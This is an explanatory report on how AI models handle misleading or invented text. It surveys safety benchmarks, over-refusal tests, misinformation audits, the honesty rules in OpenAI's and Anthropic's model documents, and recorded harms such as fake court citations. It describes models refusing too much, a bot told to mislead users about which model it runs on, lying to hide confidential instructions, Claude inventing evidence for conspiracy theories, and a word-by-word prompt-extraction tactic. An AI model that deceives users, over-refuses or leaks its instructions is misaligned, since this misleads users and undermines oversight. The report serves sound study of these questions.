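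They also calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between writing unconventional stories and writing ordinary ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it wrote made its stories more surprising and its trivia answers less accurate, and subtracting it did the reverse. Some of the drop in accuracy might come from wording, because the test accepted only exact matches to a reference answer. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which edits a model's weights to increase divergent thinking, also reports evidence that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are not separable in the weights.

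Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and variety is part of how current models are built. The two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. DoLa interferes with a model's internal predictions, and it reduced variety, as Glazer and colleagues would expect. Chain of Verification works without such interference by having the model reconsider a draft, which may lead it to ideas it would otherwise have missed. Banerjee and colleagues also increased variety by amplifying certain layers, without reducing the number of correct programs. Their result is some evidence against a fixed trade-off, although writing a working program is different from recalling a fact.

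The safest reading is that a company would probably make a model less useful to novelists by permanently suppressing its inventiveness, but not by checking its drafts. The company could also run the checks only in factual conversations, if the model can recognise them.

### The same request in different contexts

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models judge a situation as people do. It adds descriptions of who is asking and why to harmful-looking requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, each of the 450 requests has one context meant to make an answer safe and one meant to make it unsafe. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and the majority verdict became the standard.

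Context had a large effect on people's verdicts, far beyond what chance would explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority in 89 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 78 percent, with five other models in between. A model that ignored context would get one of the two combinations wrong whenever people's verdict changed, so these scores suggest the models were using it. The commercial models' most notable mistakes were in safe contexts.

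All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The scores also measure how models rate the safety of requests, and a model might rate a request safe and still refuse it. Even *CASE-Bench* contains a blanket restriction, since it labels requests about crimes against children unsafe in every context.

The same reply can be harmless to one person and risky for another, so *Personalized Safety in LLMs* presents 14,000 scenarios with and without the user's background. Knowing that a user has migraine gives a chatbot a reason to be careful about loravexine that the question alone would not.

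### Judging the answer instead of the request

In real conversations, people often give no context. OpenAI used to train its models to decide from the apparent intent of a request whether to comply fully or refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this approach failed. OpenAI's o3, a model from earlier that year, gave full details of the circuit when asked a terse technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused when a request for the same information began with "Tell me how to light".

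OpenAI's replacement, which it calls safe completion, evaluates the model's answer. The company first trains the model on examples of three responses: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. In further training, a grading system scores each of the model's replies from 0 to 1 for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, and the reward is *h* × *s*. Helpfulness includes pointing the user to something useful when the model can't do what they asked. With invented scores, a dangerous answer that fully meets the request gets 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe general answer gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

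OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old version required models to refuse anything that resembled a request for instructions. The new one bases refusal on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, though models must still refuse users who openly state a harmful aim.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a small model that differed only in this training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new training made replies to ambiguous requests safer and replies to malicious ones about as safe as before. Among replies the grader judged safe, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale. GPT-5, which had the new training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

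Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, mostly agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90 percent of the new small model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the old one's. They found the new model more helpful 53 percent of the time and less helpful 30 percent. Unsafe replies were also less serious on questions related to biological weapons, where 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

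The prompts covered illicit behaviour, erotica, hate speech and private information, but not misleading text, and the method may not suit misleading text well. A model can explain the principle of a firework circuit while leaving out the numbers that make it dangerous, but the loravexine paragraph has no dangerous part to leave out. A vaguer version would be less useful to the novelist and the trainee fact-checkers, and could mislead a patient just as easily.

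Safe completion also resembles a blanket restriction, because when intent is unclear, it gives everyone the same limited answer, including a licensed fireworks technician.

### Small changes of wording

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 tasks. Each task has a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version, matched for detail and difficulty. A set about loravexine might contain three requests for a fake trial report: one for a fact-checking class, one with no reason given, and one from somebody selling pills.

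The researchers also gave the models several paraphrases of each ambiguous request. On average, all the replies were safe for 53 percent of the tasks and all were unsafe for 21 percent. For the other 25 percent, some wordings got a safe reply and others did not. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since most of the models ran with their usual randomness and might also have given different replies to the same wording.

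When a model stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities, the grader judged 58 percent of its replies unsafe, slightly more than the 52 percent for direct answers. When a model helped with a safer version of the task instead, only 19 percent were unsafe. Models may keep to generalities more often when a request is especially risky, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, the results suggest that a model asked for a fake trial should offer something else, such as a report that identifies the drug as imaginary within the text.

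Uppaal and colleagues then took the ambiguous requests that had led to unsafe replies and asked each model what kind of reply would be appropriate. Some models chose an unrestricted answer and so had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal, though they had not given one the first time. A clearer rule would not help these models much, because they can already identify the right response.

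The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models being tested. On ambiguous requests, its harm scores differed from the average of four student annotators by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

### How often models refuse too much

Models so rarely refused the ambiguous requests outright that Uppaal and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison. A few years ago, by contrast, models refused harmless questions that only sounded dangerous, and researchers built tests such as XSTest in response. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, now lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

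Newer tests are harder or longer. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 580 single prompts, 340 of them safe, and a separate set of multi-turn conversations. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers more than 7.1 million replies and uses two other models as judges. The judges agreed much more on whether a borderline reply was safe than on which of three finer categories it belonged to. Over-refusal is therefore hard to measure when models give partial help instead of refusing outright.

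*FalseReject* (2025) gives credit for partial help, but its formula has a loophole. On harmful prompts, a model succeeds if it refuses or helps partially. On harmless ones, it succeeds if it helps partially or fully, so giving a novelist half of a villain's speech would count as a success. A model that half-answered everything would score 100 percent on both, much as one that always answers "No comment" scores as perfectly truthful on TruthfulQA.

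### Audits of false news claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in circulation. The chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to the NewsGuard text reproduced in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent, as NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the chatbots had also gained web access, which made them more useful on some questions but led them to spread more falsehoods on others.

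If every reply either declined, repeated the claim or corrected it, corrections also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share of false replies rose from about 26 to 35 percent, well short of double. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), another NewsGuard audit, counted non-answers as failures. By that standard, the chatbots improved over the year, as failures fell from 49 to 35 percent.

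The averages also hide large differences between models. The Decoder reports August 2025 error rates of 10 percent for Claude and about 17 percent for Gemini, while Perplexity's rate rose from zero to nearly 50 percent in a year. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an average of a little over 28 percent by January 2026. That audit used only ten false claims, so a few unusually convincing ones could change the result.

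The most detailed recent audit is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), carried out with NewsGuard that July. The team wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true. Six chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

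NPR passed a reply only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It failed a reply from Meta AI that repeated an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation. This seems reasonable, since many readers would have stopped reading by then. Google objected that many failed replies had useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. Full Fact ran its own checks in August 2026 and found that several models gave misinformation about fake content even after Full Fact had published articles about that content.

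Both of NPR's questions come from someone who wants to know what happened, so the audit is a fair test of how chatbots would treat a person in the patient's position. It doesn't test how they handle requests for fiction. NewsGuard's headline percentages don't distinguish between a chatbot that misinforms a sincere questioner and one that writes a false story on request, and a rule-maker would want to treat the two differently.

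An audit could test whether a chatbot matches accuracy to the setting by presenting each false story in three ways: as a sincere question, as a request for a dishonest character's line in a novel, and as a request for a news report with no reason given. A model that did so would correct the story in the first case and write the line in the second. People would disagree about the third, but it would be useful to know what current models do.

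### Purposes a model cannot check

Judges in CASE-Bench are asked to accept each context as true, but real users can invent a context. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model often can't infer a user's intent from a prompt.

A stated purpose can even be worthless as evidence. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 people who ask for a fake trial report are scammers, and that all 20 say they are writing a novel. If half of the 980 honest users say the same, then 20 of the 510 self-described novelists are scammers, or 3.9 percent, which is nearly twice the rate among all users. If only five scammers lie, the rate among self-described novelists is about 1 percent, and the claim is mildly reassuring. But more scammers will lie once they learn that it works, so relying on the claim tends to make it weaker evidence.

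A model can reasonably treat a user's admission of bad intent as true, such as a statement that the report is for selling fake pills, because hardly anyone pretends to be a scammer. Models can also use facts that the user does not control, such as whether the company set up the chatbot for hospital pharmacists or game writers.

A model can search for the drug named in a request, even though it can't verify that the user is writing a novel. A fake trial with glowing results is more dangerous when patients can buy the medicine than when the drug is invented, like loravexine, whoever asks for it. Most novelists would lose little by using an invented name.

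## What AI companies' written rules allow models to make up

A model that can't check a user's purpose has to make assumptions about it, which its developer usually chooses. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave and train the models to follow it. Both documents forbid lying but define it in a way that lets models write novels. They differ most on who can suspend the rule.

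### OpenAI's default against lying

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which covers ChatGPT and the company's other products, gives each of its instructions a level of authority. "Root" rules hold whatever anyone asks. The next level contains rules that only OpenAI can change, followed by rules that developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can also change, and then rules that users can change too. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear.

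The October 2025 version puts "Do not lie" at the user level. By default, a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties. OpenAI, a developer or a user can override this, but only with an explicit instruction. The rule covers deliberate omissions as well as false statements, so a chatbot would break it by deliberately leaving the placebo result out of its answer to the migraine patient. Evans and colleagues thought such cases too vague for their truthfulness duty, but vagueness matters less in a document for training a model, since nobody is fined when the model gets it wrong.

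In another way, the rule against lying is narrower than theirs. It covers only intentional untruths, so a chatbot that hallucinates a drug or a drug trial when advising a patient has not broken it. OpenAI classes wrong medication doses as "execution errors" and addresses them separately by telling models to avoid factual mistakes and express uncertainty.

The Spec explains its rules with sample conversations. The table shows five of them.

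| Request | Approved reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics | The model invents some | The user doesn't expect them to be true |
| A user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him | The model sympathises but makes no prediction | White lies are lies |
| A user asks a company's bot whether it runs on GPT-4, which the company wants to hide | The bot says it isn't sure | The developer gave an explicit instruction |
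| A user asks for a speech in favour of an election candidate | The model writes it | The speech has no particular target |
| A user asks for a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | The model refuses and offers a letter without the personal targeting | A root rule forbids it |

In the first example, the model attributes an unemployment rate of 2.3 percent to the Ministry of Finance. OpenAI's test is whether the *user* has a reasonable expectation of truth, and a user who has just asked for an invented number doesn't. Most of the article's readers will recognise the satire too, but 2.3 percent is not an absurd figure, and someone who sees only that sentence in a screenshot has no reason to doubt it.

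By the same test, the model could write the loravexine paragraph for the novelist or the instructor. It would probably also write it for someone who gave no reason, because OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about intentions in order to decide whether to comply. The model should refuse a user who says the report is for selling fake pills, even if it would have given the same text to someone else. Users therefore gain nothing by inventing a good reason, but a scammer who gives no reason would still get the text.

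The misleading answer from Fred, the bot in the third example, is harder to defend, because the user sincerely wants to know which model Fred runs on. The justification is that developers outrank users. OpenAI wants the model to follow the developer "without trying to police the truth" and relies on its policies for customers to deal with any abuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues more generally that models should not choose which instructions to obey. For most users it matters little which model a bot runs on. If a drug company told its bot to hide a side effect, the root rules against illicit behaviour and physical harm should stop the bot from complying, but the rule against lying would not.

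OpenAI promises that customisation of its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, will not override anything above the guideline level, including the rule against lying. It encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

A model may not tell white lies, even kind ones, but it can answer "How are you?" in the ordinary way. Since this rule is at the user level, a user who explicitly asked for comforting untruths could presumably get them. That would be close to asking for a story, because the user would know not to believe the answer.

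### Lying to keep a secret

OpenAI gives an example in which refusing to discuss a secret reveals it, although Evans and colleagues thought a system could protect secrets by consistently refusing to discuss them. Suppose a model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether it recognises the phrase "Never use the word". Refusing to answer would confirm the guess, because the model would have no reason to refuse if the guess were wrong. A user could reconstruct the whole instruction this way, one word at a time.

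OpenAI ranks a model's possible replies to questions about secret information. A good answer is best, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie and, finally, revealing the secret. Asked about a secret phrase, the model can act as if the phrase means nothing to it and, if the user insists on yes or no, answer "NO". These rules apply only to instructions explicitly marked as confidential and to dangerous information, such as a recipe for a chemical weapon. OpenAI expects such questions almost exclusively from people trying to trick the model. But an honest investigator might ask the same questions, so a model that may lie about its instructions is harder to audit.

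### The firm rule on political targeting

No instruction can override the ban on political persuasion designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups, and the ban covers accurate text too. For example, a letter to a neighbour that contains only true facts about the mayor breaks the rule if it plays on the neighbour's insecurities. A one-sided speech for a general audience is allowed.

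The user's consent doesn't lift the restriction either. In another of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for one candidate asks the model to change his mind. The approved reply gives him relevant information and the general arguments for the other side, but does not tailor the persuasion to him. Otherwise, OpenAI explains, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This is the usual argument for a blanket restriction, and in this case the father still gets most of what he asked for.

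It is less clear whether OpenAI has banned the right thing. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring an argument to the individual had less effect than presenting plenty of facts and evidence. The Spec allows a developer to run a chatbot that argues against affirmative action in every conversation, and the user may not know that the developer chose its position. So OpenAI's firmest rule covers a technique that added little in those experiments, while developers can still use a more effective one. Tailoring may become more powerful when a company has years of data about someone, which would strengthen the case for OpenAI's caution.

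### What Claude may say and what it may help with

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty standard only to sincere assertions, so Claude is not lying when it writes a persuasive essay, lists counterarguments or plays a role the user has set up. The standard does cover white lies. The constitution treats honesty as almost a hard constraint, though it does not list it as one.

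A business that builds on Claude can give it another name and personality and tell it not to reveal which model it is. Claude can then decline to say which model it is, but it should not deny being Claude. Answering "I'm not sure" would probably break this rule, because it would be a sincere assertion that misstates what Claude knows. The business can still keep the model's identity confidential, though a customer may draw conclusions from the refusal.

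The constitution's honesty rules apply only to Claude's own assertions. Whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else depends on the potential harm. For example, Claude can compile a report on manipulation tactics for a researcher, but should not help someone manipulate another person into self-harm. Claude therefore isn't lying when it writes the loravexine paragraph, whoever asks for it. If Claude refuses to write it for the pill seller, the reason is that it could harm patients.

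The constitution suggests that Claude judge harm by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best reply for the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer, because the danger is so great, while other requests are harmless enough to fulfil even if most senders have bad intentions. The formal models also compare the share of harmful senders, the harm and the benefit, but Claude has to estimate all three.

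*Claude's Constitution* lists three situations in which fixed rules make the most sense: when mistakes would have severe consequences, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Fake trial reports fit the third description well, since a user can easily claim to be a novelist, but only some fit the first.

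Askell and Carlsmith also prefer judgement because training a model on a narrow behaviour often changes its wider understanding of itself. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it is the sort of entity that puts protecting itself from blame first. By the same reasoning, a model trained to refuse all invented trials might become suspicious of novelists. Developers could test this hypothesis by training two copies of a model, one with the ban and one without, and comparing how they treat other requests for fiction.

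### The 2026 revisions of the Spec

OpenAI has changed its document twice since the summer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in the question about Boris Johnson's indictment that misled Bing's chatbot.

The larger revision came on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups the rules under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

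That sounds closer to Anthropic's approach, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is essentially the same, and users can still explicitly override user-level rules. He thinks the gap between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened. He mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. Fred is a better example by that standard, because reasonable people disagree about him.

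### Rules for customers

Usage policies bind the people who use a model, and can cover what happens to a text after the model writes it, which the model usually has no information about. OpenAI gives this lack of information as its reason for dealing with spam and scams mainly through its policies and enforcement systems, and says it may act against the accounts of people who break the rules.

This division means a model can write text that its user is not allowed to use. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. The model would write the same speech for a student in a debating club and for a campaign manager, but the manager would break the policy by using it. Because the text is identical, only a rule about use can separate the two cases.

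Anthropic's policy used to be similarly broad. In September 2025 the company replaced its general ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower one on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A local candidate can now get help with an honest campaign leaflet. However, whoever applies the new rule has to judge whether a leaflet is deceptive, while the old rule only required them to identify it as campaign material.

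Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, includes the words "in order to deceive" in most of its rules about misleading content. These rules cover impersonating someone without disclosure, making misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health, and passing off generated content as entirely human work. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. As written, the policy protects both novelists and instructors. But intent is hard to judge before anyone has been deceived, and a company that sees only the conversation may have little evidence of it either way.

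### Broad wording and refusals

Critics of these policies worry that broad wording makes chatbots refuse too many requests. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared the policies of six chatbots with international standards on free expression. It found the rules on misinformation and hate speech vague and broader than those standards would support. When it gave the chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects, they refused about 40 percent. For instance, they tended to refuse to write posts against letting transgender women compete in women's sport but were more willing to write posts in favour.

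The study doesn't show that vague policies caused the refusals. A company might write a vague policy and train a permissive model, or the reverse, and a model doesn't normally consult the customer policy before it answers. The figures are also nearly three years old, and chatbots now refuse much less. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI sides with the critics by telling models never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive, because it considers refusing to discuss something a form of agenda.

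Vague rules also leave users unsure what they can ask for, and better training won't fix that. A novelist who reads that "misinformation" is forbidden can't tell whether a speech by a crooked executive in the novel counts, and may not ask for it. Google's stated exception for artistic purposes helps with this even if nobody invokes it.

### People who never see the instruction

Explicit exceptions protect the people who give the instructions better than the people who read the results. OpenAI includes third parties among those a model should not mislead, but a user or developer can remove that protection without the third party's agreement. This applies to both Fred's customer and the reader of the satirical statistics. Anthropic protects Fred's customer but not the reader of the statistics, because Claude's honesty rules don't cover text it writes on request.

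A model could help such readers by building a clue into the text. The satirist's piece could work just as well with a Ministry of Optimism announcing the unemployment rate, and it might be funnier. A sensible default might be to include a clue unless the user asks for none, as the fact-checking instructor would. A scammer could ask just as easily, so the default would mainly prevent text from misleading readers by accident.

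### Whether models follow the documents

The companies don't claim that their models always follow these rules. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a sentence that also appeared in the version from a year earlier.

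*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec. GPT-4o scored 72 percent, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Compliance clearly improved after GPT-4o but then apparently stalled. The tests cover the whole Spec, including matters of style, so a model could do much better or worse on honesty than its overall score.

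The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues offer an independent check on how models follow these rules, although they weren't designed as one. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it made the case, often with false claims. The people it was talking to hadn't asked for a performance, so under Anthropic's rules these look like sincere assertions that Claude should not have made, unless it treated the task as persuasive writing. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or declined, even though OpenAI's Spec lets a developer override the rule against lying. Some of the theories may have fallen under the Spec's root rule on political manipulation, which would partly explain this. Still, someone who had read only the two companies' documents would probably have expected Claude to refuse and GPT-5.2 to comply.

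## Where misleading generated text has been observed to do harm

Models have written plenty of false text regardless of the companies' rules, and people have relied on some of it. The best records come from courts and scientific publishing, because anyone can look up a cited case or article and find that it doesn't exist. Harm to private individuals is much less well documented.

### Invented cases in court

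Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 2,334 decisions in late November 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, though he makes some exceptions.

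The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers, who had only a limited research subscription, used ChatGPT and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. These opinions would have been harmless in a legal thriller, but a judge takes a lawyer's signature on a brief to mean that someone has checked the decisions it cites.

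Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64 percent of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18 percent to lawyers. People without lawyers often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they can't afford the legal databases they would need to check.

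In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 cases involving American lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90 percent of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the American profession, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless than those at big firms, though they do have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

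Opposing lawyers catch many of the fake citations, and judges or their clerks catch others, but neither check is reliable. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges, preparing for oral argument, noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases and asked the opposing lawyer why nobody had raised them. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order because it relied on two cases that didn't exist.

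That order is unusual because in most of the recorded cases the invented material did not fool the judge, and the harm came from having to uncover it. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* quotes New York judge Linda Kevins on the time and money that the opposing party and the court lose, and on the damage to judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. It adds that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. The filings that did the most damage may be missing from the database, since a fake that nobody notices never leads to a decision about it.

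### Whether the court cases are becoming rarer

Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Part of the fall may be a delay in counting. The 2026 figures, including 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, Charlotin has since found more than 200 older cases, and he will probably find more from this summer.

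The accuracy of ChatGPT's legal citations did not improve steadily before 2026. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive versions of free ChatGPT on the same 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25 percent of GPT-3.5's case citations named a case that didn't exist or gave the reference for a different one. The error rate fell to 1.2 percent with the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, but rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The later models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

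*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares an earlier count of American cases in the database with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the United States since the start of 2023, and finds a rate of about one in 41,000. As Clio points out, the count includes only the fakes that someone caught. The 40 million must also include many cases in which nobody used AI for research, so the rate doesn't measure the risk to a lawyer who uses a chatbot.

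### References to papers that don't exist

Scientific papers contain far more invented references than court filings do, and fewer people have a reason to look for them. A lawyer benefits from exposing an opponent's fake case, but a peer reviewer gets no reward for looking up forty references.

Two large audits disagree about how common fabricated references are. In a letter to *The Lancet*, reported by Retraction Watch, Maxim Topaz and colleagues found that one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 contained a fabricated reference. According to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, they found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.27 percent of references in a similar body of biomedical papers, or one in 370, were hallucinated by August 2025. Across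 that collection and three preprint servers, it estimates a total of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

The gap probably comes mainly from differences in method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the *Lancet* team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for articles. A made-up article has no genuine identifier, so this rule may have excluded most of the fakes. The team's average also includes 2023, when fakes were rare. *Practical Neurology* adds that the team checked how many of its flagged references were fake but not how many fakes it had missed.

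Zhao and colleagues instead counted references whose titles matched nothing in several scholarly databases, and subtracted the mismatch rate from before ChatGPT. This method catches more fake references, but it can't identify which ones are fake. The researchers also attribute the whole increase to AI, with some support, since papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references. I find their figure more believable as an estimate of scale, while the *Lancet* count is a lower bound.

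Conference proceedings show the same rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences and their workshops. The number of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, and such papers made up 3.7 percent of all papers at the last conference of that year. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, and concluded that they are still rare but no longer isolated.

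Most affected papers contain only one or two fake references among dozens of genuine ones, which makes the fakes hard to spot. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of the non-existent references submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators. When they followed biology preprints into journals, 85 percent of the fakes were still there after peer review. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

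The harm a fake reference does depends on how the paper uses it. One that only adds background to an introduction wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, but one that supports a dose, or that a review counts as evidence, could mislead doctors. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* makes a similar distinction, arguing that invented citations may amount to misconduct when they function as data. None of these audits traced a fake reference to a patient who got the wrong treatment.

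### A government report with invented sources

In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte's Australian firm would repay part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report on automated penalties in the welfare system. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that didn't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte replaced the report with a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar case in the United States, where a prominent government report on children's health contained fake citations.

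The Australian department said that the recommendations had not changed. That is some reassurance about the recommendations, but it also suggests that the argument did not depend on the references. The government had paid for research, and the footnotes were its main assurance that someone had done it. Rudge caught the errors because he knew the field.

### Bromide instead of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the clearest medical case. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks.

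The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The doctors suspect that the man had read about a substitution meant for another purpose, such as cleaning.

If so, the statement that hurt him may have been true. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, and a ban on saying so would keep correct information from chemistry students. The answer was dangerous because he meant to eat the bromide. A question about his purpose, or a plain warning, might have prevented the harm.

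A single case report can't show how often misleading generated text causes harm. Bromide poisoning is also rare enough today that doctors investigate it and publish the cases. But if a migraine patient puts off an effective treatment because of a chatbot's answer, they have more migraines, and their doctor may never learn why.

### Propaganda and fraud

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have banned for misuse. These reports cover deliberate deception and sometimes say how many people saw the text. OpenAI rates influence operations on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 means the material stayed on one platform and 6 is the greatest impact. The table covers cases from three OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

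| Operation | What ChatGPT wrote | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian content farm | Batches of posts for accounts on X and Telegram | From 57 to more than 150,000 views per post in one batch | 3 |
| Campaign about Africa, probably Russian | Articles and posts praising Russia | Few followers on Facebook, but articles on African news sites | 4 |
| Campaign for an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Articles and comments | Few reactions on Facebook, but some articles on regional news sites | 4 |
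| Fake Russian-run think tank | Posts promoting its website | Few views on most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3 |
| Two Chinese campaigns on American technology policy | Comments and cartoons | Little or none | 1 |

The first row comes close to a natural experiment. One prompt produced seven posts, and six accounts on X each published a different one. The most-viewed post came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. The wording differed between posts, but OpenAI is surely right that the number of followers mattered more than the use of AI.

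News sites were the other way to reach readers. The campaign about Africa placed articles there under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI could find no credible trace of him, but readers had reason to think an editor had vetted him.

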